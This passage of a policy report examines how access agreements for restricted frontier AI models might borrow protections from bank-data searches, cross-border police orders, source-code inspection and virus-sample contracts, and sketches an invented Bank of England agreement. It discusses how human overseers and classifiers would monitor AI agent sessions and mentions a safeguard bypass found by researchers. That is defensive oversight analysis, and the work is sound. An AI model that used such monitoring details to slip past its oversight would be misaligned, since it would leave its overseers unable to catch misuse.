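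## Protections from agreements on financial data, evidence, source code and pathogens

A hosted model stays with its supplier, unlike an exported reactor or missile. Other agreements let one side use or inspect something sensitive while the other keeps some control over it. American officials search European bank records, British police order data from American companies, British engineers have examined Huawei's source code, and vaccine makers receive virus samples under standard contracts. The test for borrowing their protections is the same as for nuclear and arms agreements.

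### Searches of European bank data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages stored in the United States. Analysts searched them for signs of terrorist financing under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. In 2010 SWIFT stopped keeping a copy of every message on its American server, so the Treasury needed the European Union's agreement to get the messages no longer stored there. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement and approved a revised one that July.

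The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010) contains the procedure:

1. The Treasury sends its order to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The order must specify the data, justify the need for them, ask for as little as possible and leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.
2. Europol checks the order against those requirements. SWIFT has to hand over the data only once Europol has approved the order.
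3. The Treasury stores the data apart from its other databases. Before each search, an analyst must record a reason to believe that the subject has a link to terrorism.
4. Independent overseers watch searches as they happen or check them afterwards. They can demand a better justification or block a search. The European Commission appoints one of them, who needs American security clearance.
5. Officials from both sides regularly review the arrangement, including a random sample of searches.

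The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches in that time. The overseers checked all of them within one working day, most in real time. They questioned 697 searches (2.3 per cent) and blocked 114 (0.4 per cent) because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury did not share any results until the overseers had finished their checks.

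The counts show that the overseers used their powers, but not how many bad searches they let through. The joint review team examined 20 searches and found no breach, which is weak evidence that breaches were rare. If one search in 20 had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no breach 36 per cent of the time. The team would have needed to examine 59 searches for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach.

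Europol's check is harder to judge. Europol received 33 orders, spent about two days on each and never had to ask for more information. This may be because the Treasury had learned what Europol wanted, having expanded its paperwork at Europol's request. But almost half of the leads from all the searches go to Europol, so the agency benefits from the orders it approves. Statewatch's *EU-USA COOPERATION* quotes Europol's supervisory body, which saw "a massive, regular, data transfer" despite the rule that orders be narrow. An access agreement should avoid this conflict of interest. For example, a ministry's intelligence service should not approve the ministry's requests to write exploits.

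### Whether overseers could keep up with a model

The programme had four overseers, three appointed by SWIFT and one by the Commission. They handled an average of 828 searches a month, or about ten each per working day. An AI agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day, and reviewing them all at the same pace would require more than 860 overseers.

Overseers could instead approve whole tasks, so that one approval could cover tens of thousands of actions. A bank might ask to test three named payment systems for a week. An overseer would check that the bank owns the systems and that the work needs the functions the bank has requested. Software would then restrict the agent to those systems.

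They could also review only the sessions that classifiers flag. In the earlier invented example, a narrow declared purpose cut the number of flags from 10,094 to 1,095 per million sessions. If the million sessions took place in one month, reviewing the flagged ones at the Treasury programme's pace would take six overseers with the narrow purpose and 49 without it.

Holding back a model's results until they have been checked would work for some uses. A bank can usually wait a day for an exploit that proves a flaw is dangerous, but a hospital under attack can't wait that long for advice. An agent's action can't be held back once it has reached someone else's server, so it has to be checked beforehand, which in practice means automatically.

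A foreign customer could also use overseers for its own protection. The bank-data overseers protect people whose records a foreign government holds, and a ministry has a similar worry when an American provider stores its prompts. The ministry's government could choose an overseer to check each request by the provider's staff to open stored prompts before anyone read them. This would be closer to the bank-data arrangement than having an overseer watch the ministry. Staff open stored prompts only occasionally, so there should be few enough requests for people to check.

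### British orders to American companies

American law generally stops companies such as Google from giving foreign police the content of users' messages. British investigators used to have to ask the US government to obtain the material through American courts, which was slow. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows agreements that let foreign authorities send their orders directly to American companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022, and by March 2025 Australia was the only other country with one. The Trump administration has paused work on an agreement with the EU, according to the Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*.

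According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, an order must concern a crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, and it must identify a specific account, person or device. Britain may not intentionally target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere, or anyone else in the United States. The United States may not target people in Britain, but it may target Britons elsewhere. An authority in the issuing country must certify that the order complies with the agreement.

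A company that thinks Britain has wrongly used the agreement for an order can object to the British authority first and to its American counterpart if that fails. If the American authority sides with the company, the agreement no longer covers the order. The two governments review each other's compliance within the first year and periodically after that, but they may not take a dispute to any court. The agreement lasts five years unless they extend it. The US attorney general must also review every five years whether Britain still qualifies and, when renewing that finding, report any problems to Congress, according to the statute as reproduced by Justia.

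*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) summarises the first such report, which came out in late 2024. Britain had sent American companies 20,142 requests by October 2024, nearly all of them under its surveillance law and mostly for wiretaps. The United States had sent British companies 63. Britain said that the agreement had contributed to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024. Salgado, who used to run Google's law enforcement and information security work, complains that nobody can tell from the report how many of the wiretaps were useful or how many Americans they swept up. There is no published evidence on whether the targeting limits worked well.

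For the renewal, the Justice Department certified that British law had "robust" protections for privacy. A few months later, the press reported that Britain had ordered Apple to remove a form of encryption from iPhone backups worldwide. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, called the demand "egregious", and that two members of Congress asked the attorney general to re-examine the certification.

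The report to Congress had not mentioned the demand. Salgado suggests that the department either didn't know about it or was respecting a British request for secrecy. Companies had warned the department that British powers could be used in this way, but it treated the warning as irrelevant to the legal test for renewal. One company also said that British secrecy rules limited what it could tell American officials. A provider's right to object is much less useful if it can't tell its own government what it has been asked to do. Any access agreement should therefore let the provider disclose a foreign government's demands to a cleared official at home.

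With that change, the objection procedure would suit requests from foreign ministries. A British ministry could ask Anthropic directly for a restricted function, with a British authority certifying that the request fits the agreement. If Anthropic had doubts, it could raise them with British officials and then with American officials. The American officials would decide only the disputed cases, whereas in July 2026 they were reportedly approving each customer.

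However, the procedure would not have helped anyone in June, because it assumes that the demand comes from a foreign government and that the provider's own government will protect the provider. Lutnick's order came from the provider's own government, so the last appeal would have gone back to the government that issued it. To protect foreign customers, an agreement would have to let their governments challenge such an order too.

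Salgado's figures show that Britain used the agreement about 320 times as often as the United States did, so it would lose far more if the agreement ended. A country without its own frontier developer would be in the same position under an agreement on model access, so a reciprocal right to withdraw would mostly strengthen the American side.

### Inspecting source code

An outside evaluator examining a model on the provider's machines is in a similar position to a government engineer reading a foreign company's source code. Both can inspect the model or code, but they also need to know whether their conclusions apply to the product people use.

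The best-documented case is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Huawei opened it in 2010 under an arrangement with the British government so that engineers could look for flaws in equipment meant for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the engineers needed British security clearance. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official published annual reports on the centre's work. Outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

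The centre found many flaws. According to the board's 2019 report, one product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A flaw in one version would have required engineers to find and update every copy of that version. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had planted the defects.

Yet the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. One reason was that computers run a compiled version of a program, which people can't easily read. To check it, an inspector can compile the source code herself and compare the result with the software in the network. The board's 2018 report said that the centre had been unable to confirm that British networks were running the code its engineers had inspected, because of how Huawei built its software.

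Microsoft's Government Security Program, which began in 2003, offers a more limited form of inspection. Government engineers can examine the source code of Windows and other products through a controlled connection or at "transparency centres" that Microsoft runs in several countries. Russia and China were among the first governments to join, and Microsoft has said that more than 45 countries and international organisations take part. The program has no equivalent of the Huawei board. Inspections may reassure the agencies that carry them out, but the agencies generally don't publish what they find, so other Windows users, such as hospitals, have no verdict to rely on.

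Matching the inspected version to the one in use is easier with AI models than with source code, but reading a model reveals much less. A provider can compute a fingerprint of the weights file that the evaluator tested, and attestation can show whether the machines serving customers have loaded the same file. But nobody can tell from reading the weights that a model won't attack someone else's server. The evaluator has to run the model, so the findings cover only the behaviour tested.

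A provider can also change its classifiers or the model's standing instructions without changing the fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint should therefore cover those parts too, and the provider should have to tell the evaluator when they change. Minor changes could wait for the next scheduled test, but a change that relaxes a cyber safeguard should require a new test.

Huawei and Microsoft accepted inspection because they wanted to sell to the countries inspecting them. Britain has less leverage over a model that an American company would rather keep from most foreigners, so AISI's access depends on the developers' consent.

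Good inspection can't remove every risk of dependence. In July 2020 Britain ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was an American restriction on Huawei's chip supply, which would force Huawei to redesign its products with parts the NCSC could not vouch for. Britain had spent ten years examining Huawei's code, but that work couldn't establish whether the company's future chips would be secure. Similarly, a favourable AISI report would be of little help to a British bank if Washington withdrew the model.

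### Contracts for virus samples

Governments can also set standard contract terms for private companies that use something dangerous, as the World Health Organization (WHO) does for influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

The system grew out of a dispute with Indonesia. Countries used to send flu samples to WHO's laboratory network for free, and vaccine makers could obtain them from there. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, complaining that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members resolved the dispute in May 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework is not a treaty, but it includes two standard contracts.

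The first agreement covers transfers between laboratories in the network. The second is between WHO and an outside recipient, such as a vaccine company or a university. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. It can, for example, donate about 10 per cent of its vaccine output during a pandemic, reserve a similar share for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Universities have much lighter duties. Recipients may pass samples only to someone who has also signed a contract with WHO, and they must report the transfer. If negotiation fails, disputes go to binding arbitration.

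Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution. The framework set the total at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year. By the end of the 2010s, more than a dozen manufacturers had signed, and WHO expected their promises to yield over 400 million doses of vaccine in a pandemic. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so those promises are untested. A government might well block a factory on its territory from exporting vaccine while its own citizens were waiting for doses.

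#### Binding firms without a treaty

WHO's experience suggests that a contract can bind a company even if its government has made no commitments. The companies signed because they wanted samples that the network would not otherwise give them. Providers have similar leverage, since they can refuse access to a restricted model. A bank in Frankfurt and a security firm in Seoul could sign the same contract, with rules on permitted uses, reporting and onward transfer. Arbitration would also be practical, because an existing treaty, the New York Convention of 1958, requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards.

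When each provider sets its own terms, a security firm that dislikes Anthropic's can go to OpenAI. A common contract would prevent this among the providers that adopted it, which is an important advantage. WHO's network deals with every company on the basis of the same document, so a manufacturer can't look for a laboratory with easier conditions. Competition authorities would, however, want to be sure that the AI providers were not also agreeing on prices.

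The exchange of benefits needs more thought. A user could reasonably promise to report flaws it finds in open-source software to the people who maintain it, so that its privileged access also helps people without it. A provider could reserve part of its computing capacity for hospitals in poorer countries, much as vaccine makers reserve doses. But WHO could ask companies for such commitments because countries supplied the viruses. The hospitals supply nothing the provider needs, so the provider's promise would probably depend on charity or on pressure from governments with large markets.

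Contracts also cannot effectively constrain three groups. A laboratory that copies a model through false accounts never intended to keep its promises, and an arbitration award against it would be hard to collect. A ministry may sign but claim immunity when the provider tries to seize its property. The Commerce Department is not a party to the contract, so it could still order the provider to break it.

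### Protections that transfer, change or fail

The requirement to record a reason before each search is easy to apply to AI access. A provider's software could block a cyber session until the user enters the systems to be tested and the name of the person who gave permission. A dishonest user can make these up, but an auditor can later call the person named. The UK–US agreement also lets either government exclude one category of orders while the rest of the agreement continues. Commerce could likewise suspend exploit-writing for one group of customers and let them keep scanning their own code. Providers already switch such functions on and off separately. WHO's rule that samples may go only to other signatories also works for shared accounts and for services that a security firm sells to its clients.

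Targeting limits need to change because a company can easily recognise its own accounts but can't tell who owns a server elsewhere. The provider could give the customer a random code to place on the server to prove control of it, as website owners already do for their sites. An intruder could also place the code, so the provider should check the server's address against the customer's registered systems too.

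A five-year term is also too long, given how much models' cyber abilities advanced in 2026 alone. One year would be more sensible, with an extra review whenever the provider offers a substantially more capable model. The reviewers should choose their own sample of sessions, and it should be much larger than 20.

The bank-data agreement's ban on automated profiling would not work at all for restricted AI models. The ban protects people whose payments have nothing to do with terrorism, but an AI provider that followed it would have to switch off the classifiers that detect misuse. Human review of every action would not work either, because there are too few overseers.

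WHO's rules on virus samples cover the virus but not its published genetic sequence, so a company can now build a vaccine from the sequence without receiving a sample or signing the contract. This gap would be worse for AI models, since a finished exploit made with a model can reach people who have no agreement with the provider.

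## Agreements between governments on access to models

The US government can order a provider to cut off a foreign bank's access to a restricted model, even if the provider has promised that access. Only the government can promise not to give such an order, and allies had no such promise in June 2026. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* explains that no single agreement gave Europe its access to American technology. That access grew out of security ties, trade and private investment, and Europeans came to assume it would last.

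### Five kinds of instrument

Under international law, a written agreement between states is binding if they intend it to be. American law divides these agreements into treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and executive agreements, which the president can conclude without that vote, often under powers that Congress has granted. The CLOUD Act agreement with Britain is an example of an executive agreement. Memoranda and declarations usually record only what governments intend to do, although whether they are binding depends more on their wording than on their title.

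| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | The other states, or a tribunal if the treaty provides for one | Usually by notice |
| Executive agreement | The states that conclude it | The same as for a treaty | By notice or on a fixed date |
| Memorandum | Usually nobody in law | Nobody, though either side can complain or stop cooperating | Whenever either side stops following it |
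| Political declaration | Nobody in law | Nobody, though breaking it can cost a government trust | Whenever a signatory ignores it |
| Private contract | The provider and the customer | A court or an arbitrator | On its own terms, or when a government order makes it illegal to perform |

*"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* quotes Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI-risk company Gladstone AI, as calling a treaty with China a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it. A treaty with Britain would be less controversial but would still need up to 67 Senate votes.

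An executive agreement seems the best choice for model access, because it binds both governments without a Senate vote. But it would not by itself remove Commerce's power to send another "is informed" letter, so Commerce would also have to write an exception into its export regulations. The State Department made a similar exception in 2024, letting approved companies in Britain and Australia receive most American defence items without individual licences. If a later administration repealed the exception for models, the British government could complain of a breach, but a British bank probably could not sue over it in an American court.

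### The San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025 the United States began Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the supply chains for AI. The most recent agreement between the United States and its partners is the San Francisco Declaration, a political declaration it signed on 15 November 2026 with nine other participants: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration refers to AI as "super intelligence" or SI, the term the Trump administration prefers.

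Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories declare a common understanding that they need to protect critical infrastructure and "sensitive technologies". These technologies include software and knowledge whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They also include technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security.

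Model weights plausibly fit that description, and a distilled copy might too. But the text never mentions models or weights, and it concerns technologies "essential to SI supply chains". A signatory could argue that this phrase means the chips and tools used to make a model, not the finished model.

The declaration calls protection against theft and illicit transfer "a shared endeavor", but it sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to pass a law, investigate a theft or punish a thief. Business Today makes it sound firmer by reporting that it commits signatories to strengthening safeguards.

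The declaration says even less about access. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the text grants no access to any country, company or model. The preamble is more specific about restricting access, calling for cooperation in enforcing each participant's policies against "undue access, influence, or control". *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, from Israel National News, also describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central aim.

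The signatories plan to set up five working groups, covering pro-innovation policy, the use of SI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and SI security and resilience. The group on key sectors or the one on security could take up access for hospitals and banks, but the State Department's summary doesn't assign the subject to either.

More governments may have joined since. A News, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. There seems to be no public confirmation that they did.

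Membership of Pax Silica has not protected anyone's access so far. According to VOA, an American state broadcaster, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025. Six months later, Lutnick's first letter barred their citizens from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 along with everyone else's. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, when European customers still had no access to the two models.

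MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration that week, which favours pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation. Washington therefore got partners' support for its AI policy without first restoring their access to its best models.

### Bilateral agreements and the G7

Britain has more specific agreements with the United States, but they are weak too. The two countries' AI institutes reached an agreement in 2024, and in September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that calls for AISI and CAISI to work more closely on the most advanced models. The memorandum creates no legal duties and doesn't promise Britain access to any particular model. The United States reportedly paused it three months later because of a trade dispute. Neither agreement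 protected AISI's access in September 2026.

The United States signed similar memoranda with Japan and South Korea in October 2025. South Korea's memorandum did not prevent SK Telecom from losing its place in Glasswing. The United States also has an AI Acceleration Partnership with the Emirates, which Helberg praised at the June summit described in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The partnership grew out of the May 2025 deal on a large AI campus, so it mainly concerns chips and data centres.

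G7 leaders came closest to discussing a general right of access when they met in France from 15 to 17 June, days after the first Lutnick letter. Glasswing's foreign members, which included organisations from France, Germany, Italy and Japan, had just lost access to Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models for cyber defence.

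President Macron argued that the scheme was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But the summit ended without an agreement, and Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption (Clubic, *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*). The export controls ended two weeks later, which probably removed much of the pressure to finish the scheme.

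The American government had reasons to leave it unfinished. A published list of trusted partners would offend the countries left off and make it harder to refuse access to those included. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models as a new instrument of American influence, and the government would lose some of that influence if it gave up the right to withdraw access.

### The United States and China

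The United States and China have discussed warning each other about AI accidents, but not sharing models. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA reported in mid-November, citing Reuters, that the incident channel was not yet working and that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

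The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but that they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. An unwritten understanding is even weaker than a declaration, because nobody can check what the leaders agreed to.

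A working incident channel between the US and China would still be useful for access agreements. If an AI agent run by an authorised British user attacked a bank in Shanghai by mistake, the US government could quickly tell the Chinese government that the attack was an accident and help to stop it.

China objects to the American approach of working through selected partners. After the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. This is a weak argument for giving China itself access to restricted models, given the espionage and distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese groups. It is much stronger when applied to countries that have done nothing similar and still cannot get access.

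### Proposals for binding agreements

Most proposals for binding agreements would limit how companies develop AI, not decide who may use it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that sets a training compute threshold. Above it, auditors would examine the model, its security and the company's management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in the Just Security article *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited.

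*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency and a non-proliferation agreement for AI, as well as an American-led partnership with allies. Access to advanced chips would be the incentive for countries to accept the rules. Governments could offer hosted access to restricted models in the same way, and that access would be easier to withdraw than chips if a country broke the rules.

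Middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members have money and influence but no frontier developer of their own. LaForge and Orr want them to act together and open their markets only to AI companies that accept testing and independent audits (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). This could work well for products that companies want to sell everywhere, but it gives the countries less influence over a restricted model with a few hundred customers. It also puts only indirect pressure on the US government, which caused the June cut-off.

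In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht recommends that countries buy access to the best models through several overlapping deals and also have somewhat weaker models of their own. He thinks countries that try to build their own frontier models will waste time and money. ORF Middle East similarly argues that middle powers need ways to leave a supplier instead of depending on being selected by one.

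Countries already have an alternative to US models for ordinary work. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that leading Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 in the near term. A country that wants the strongest cyber model therefore still has to deal with the United States.

#### Objections

Governments dislike giving an outside body power over their companies. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out a network of foreign institutes that could pause an American laboratory. An access agreement would require less of the United States, which would keep its power to restrict models but agree to follow a procedure when using it against one ally.

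Limits on development are hard to verify. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. A model's weights have no comparable outward sign of what the model will do.

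Better inspection can also expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the Americans wanted seven. They never agreed, partly because inspectors could also spy, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests. The article argues that the trade-off between verification and secrecy will be worse for AI, because better analysis lets inspectors infer more from what they see. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments develop verification technology now so that agreements are possible later.

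An access agreement mostly avoids this problem because the provider already has records of how the customer uses the model. The United States' promise not to cut the customer off is even easier to verify, because the customer would notice a cutoff within minutes. The difficulty is getting the United States to make and keep that promise.

A negotiated text may also be out of date before it takes effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points to a solution in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. An access agreement could likewise put the procedures in the main text and the list of models in an annex that officials can change within days.

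The hardest objection to answer is that agreements between the United States and rich allies would exclude developing countries. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), which calls for a strong UN role, says that most African and other developing countries use frontier models without producing them, yet may suffer a disproportionate share of the cyberattacks and fraud. The agreements would do little for these countries, and might harm them if attackers turned to less protected targets. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restricting models could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies while doing little to repair weak systems.

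Publishing the conditions for access would be fairer than granting access by invitation, because any country could then try to qualify. Poorer countries would still need help to meet the conditions, or a service that repairs their software without giving them direct access to the model.

### An agreement for one financial regulator

In June, the G7 leaders asked finance officials and regulators to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability. Suppose the Bank of England, which supervises British banks, wants to use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in ten of them. It already oversees CBEST, a scheme in which approved testers simulate real attacks on a bank's live systems.

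Two documents would be necessary. The British and American governments would sign an executive agreement, because a contract can't bind the US Department of Commerce. The Bank of England would also sign a contract with Anthropic, because an agreement between governments doesn't oblige a private company to provide a service. The terms below are invented, and each would appear in the document that binds the party that has to follow it.

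| Clause | Term | Status | Who would resist most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hosted use of Mythos 5 on systems that the ten banks have registered | Existing practice | The banks |
| Users | 20 named staff with British security clearance, whatever their nationality | Borrowed from defence trade | Commerce |
| Purpose | Finding and repairing flaws, with no use for intelligence and no fines for flaws repaired on time | Defensive use is existing practice, the rest is untested | The British government |
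| Logs | The Bank of England keeps records for 90 days, and a neutral monitor can open them after an alert | Local custody is existing practice, the monitor is borrowed from the bank-data agreement | The Bank of England |
| Onward transfer | Exploits go only to the affected bank, flaws go to the software's maker within seven days, and nobody trains another model on the answers | Borrowed from nuclear and virus-sharing agreements | The British government |
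| Incidents | The Bank of England and Anthropic tell each other and both governments within 24 hours if an agent contacts an unregistered system | Untested in this form | Anthropic |
| Suspension | Anthropic can suspend a suspected user at once. Washington gives 30 days' notice and the type of reason, except in an emergency | Anthropic's power is existing practice, the limits on Washington are borrowed from nuclear agreements | Commerce |
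| Continuity | Code scanning and patching continue unless the Bank of England itself broke the terms | Untested | Commerce |
| Dispute | A joint technical panel reports in five working days, the governments settle what remains, and contract claims go to arbitration | Borrowed from the CLOUD Act agreement and commercial contracts | Commerce |
| Expiry | One year, with a review for each stronger model. Duties about exploits continue afterwards | Borrowed from nuclear agreements, with a shorter term | The Bank of England |

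The banks would worry that their regulator might punish them for flaws the model found, and they could respond by registering only their best-maintained systems, leaving the weaker ones untested. The agreement therefore rules out fines for flaws that a bank repairs by an agreed deadline. The Bank of England could still act against a bank that ignored the flaws.

The US Commerce Department would have to accept British security clearance in place of its own check. Clearance is a better test than nationality because it covers a person's finances, foreign ties and history, but requiring it could exclude some regulators. A regulator in Nairobi may have equally honest staff, but the US government might not trust its vetting, so it would probably have to rely on a service run by the provider's own staff.

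Outsiders could hardly verify the ban on intelligence use, but the seven-day rule makes breaking it less useful. Once the software's maker has published a fix, the exploit works only against systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. British intelligence officials would dislike the rule for the same reason. The protection is only partial, because some fixes would take the maker months.

The neutral monitor would have little to read. If each of the 20 users runs two sessions a day for 250 working days, they produce 10,000 sessions a year. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them would raise 10 false alarms a year, and one with a 1 per cent error rate would raise 100, or about two a week. One part-time monitor could manage either number. Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 would give the monitor more time to trace an exploit that turned up in an attack.

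The US government would want something in return for limiting its own powers. One benefit would be learning about flaws in software that American banks also use, because the software's makers would hear of them within a week. Britain could also promise to prosecute anyone on its territory who stole or resold access, which would make the San Francisco Declaration's language on illicit transfer binding on at least one signatory.

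The main test of the agreement would be another letter to Anthropic like the one of 12 June. If the US government declared an emergency, exploit writing would stop the same day, but the banks could keep scanning and patching their code. The government would have to say whether the cause was a user's conduct, a flaw in the model or a wider security decision.

If the cause was a bypass like the one Amazon's researchers found, the panel could report within a week that the bypass gave these users nothing new, since they already had permission to write exploits. If the US government was worried about diversion to foreign military intelligence, the panel could examine 20 named people instead of all foreigners. Either finding could allow full access to resume in well under the 18 days that the June restrictions lasted.

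The US government could still reject the report. Britain could then cite a binding promise and perhaps withhold some of its own cooperation, but no court could order Anthropic to restore access to the model.
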